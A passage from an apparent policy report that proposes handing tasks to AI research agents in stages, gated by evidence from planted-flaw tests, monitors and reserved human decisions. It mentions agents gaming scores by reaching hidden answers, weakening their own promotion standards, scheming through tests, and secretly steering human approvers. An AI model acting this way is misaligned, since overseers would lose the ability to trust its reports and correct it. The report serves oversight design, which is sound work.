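People can hand over one kind of task to AI at a time, instead of checking everything or deferring on everything. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes giving clinical systems authority in stages, starting with recommendations that people always review, with the level of evidence determining what a system may do at each stage. The table applies this idea to a developer's research agents, using measures that Pistillo and colleagues suggest and tests described earlier in this report.

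| What agents take on | What people keep | Evidence that justifies the step | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, coding and searching | Checking every output | Ordinary accuracy tests | Errors that reviewers often miss |
| Experiments with a trusted score | Choosing the score, and reading the winning methods | Gains hold on hidden examples and on the model where the developer will use them | A gain vanishes on fresh data, or an agent gets at the hidden answers |
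| First review of other agents' work | A random sample and every serious warning | Monitors and people together catch all of 59 planted flaws | A serious flaw gets through, or warnings pile up |
| Choosing experiments within a fixed budget | The goals, the measures and the budget | Agents rediscover findings that the developer kept out of their training data, and stronger reviewers confirm their judgement | An agent exceeds its budget, or nobody can explain why a line of research matters |
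| Advice on reserved decisions | The decisions themselves | People reject flawed proposals that a tester has planted | An agent makes a reserved decision, or people approve the planted proposals |

The developer should publish its list of reserved decisions before it hands anything over. Pistillo and colleagues suggest including large training runs, releases inside and outside the company, and any loosening of oversight. The list should also include changes to the table, because agents could otherwise lower the standard for their own promotion.

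Catching all 59 planted flaws, or 92 of 93, suggests that the company misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar ones, by the same arithmetic as for the office's sample of records. A tester should plant the flaws throughout the agents' work, not only in the records that people read, since people read so few. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind that included the human reviewers. They caution that people and models may both be more careful when they suspect a test, so real miss rates are probably higher. A scheming model could also pass the test, so the reserved decisions stay with people however good the scores are.

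A human signature on those decisions is not enough. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The planted proposals show whether the signers are still judging for themselves. If the signers approve most of the bad proposals, the company should give those decisions to a different team.

Companies should also test how quickly they can respond to warnings. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of warnings would be worse. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 records a week, and at that rate they would need nearly two years to review 5,000 warnings. The company could work faster in an emergency, but it should run drills to find out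 how much faster, and agents should stop automatically when the queue passes a limit that people set in advance.

A developer needs a full set of tests to give agents a new task, but a single serious failure should be enough to take it back. A new model should start near the top of the table and repeat the tests, because evidence about its predecessor may not apply. People can take a task back only if they can still do it, so the developer, like the office, needs some staff who regularly work without AI. It should not hand over a task that nobody could resume.

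The office could recommend that the minister make these rules a condition of the release and have outside testers plant the flaws. If the rules applied to every developer that sells in the country, a cautious company would lose less by following them.
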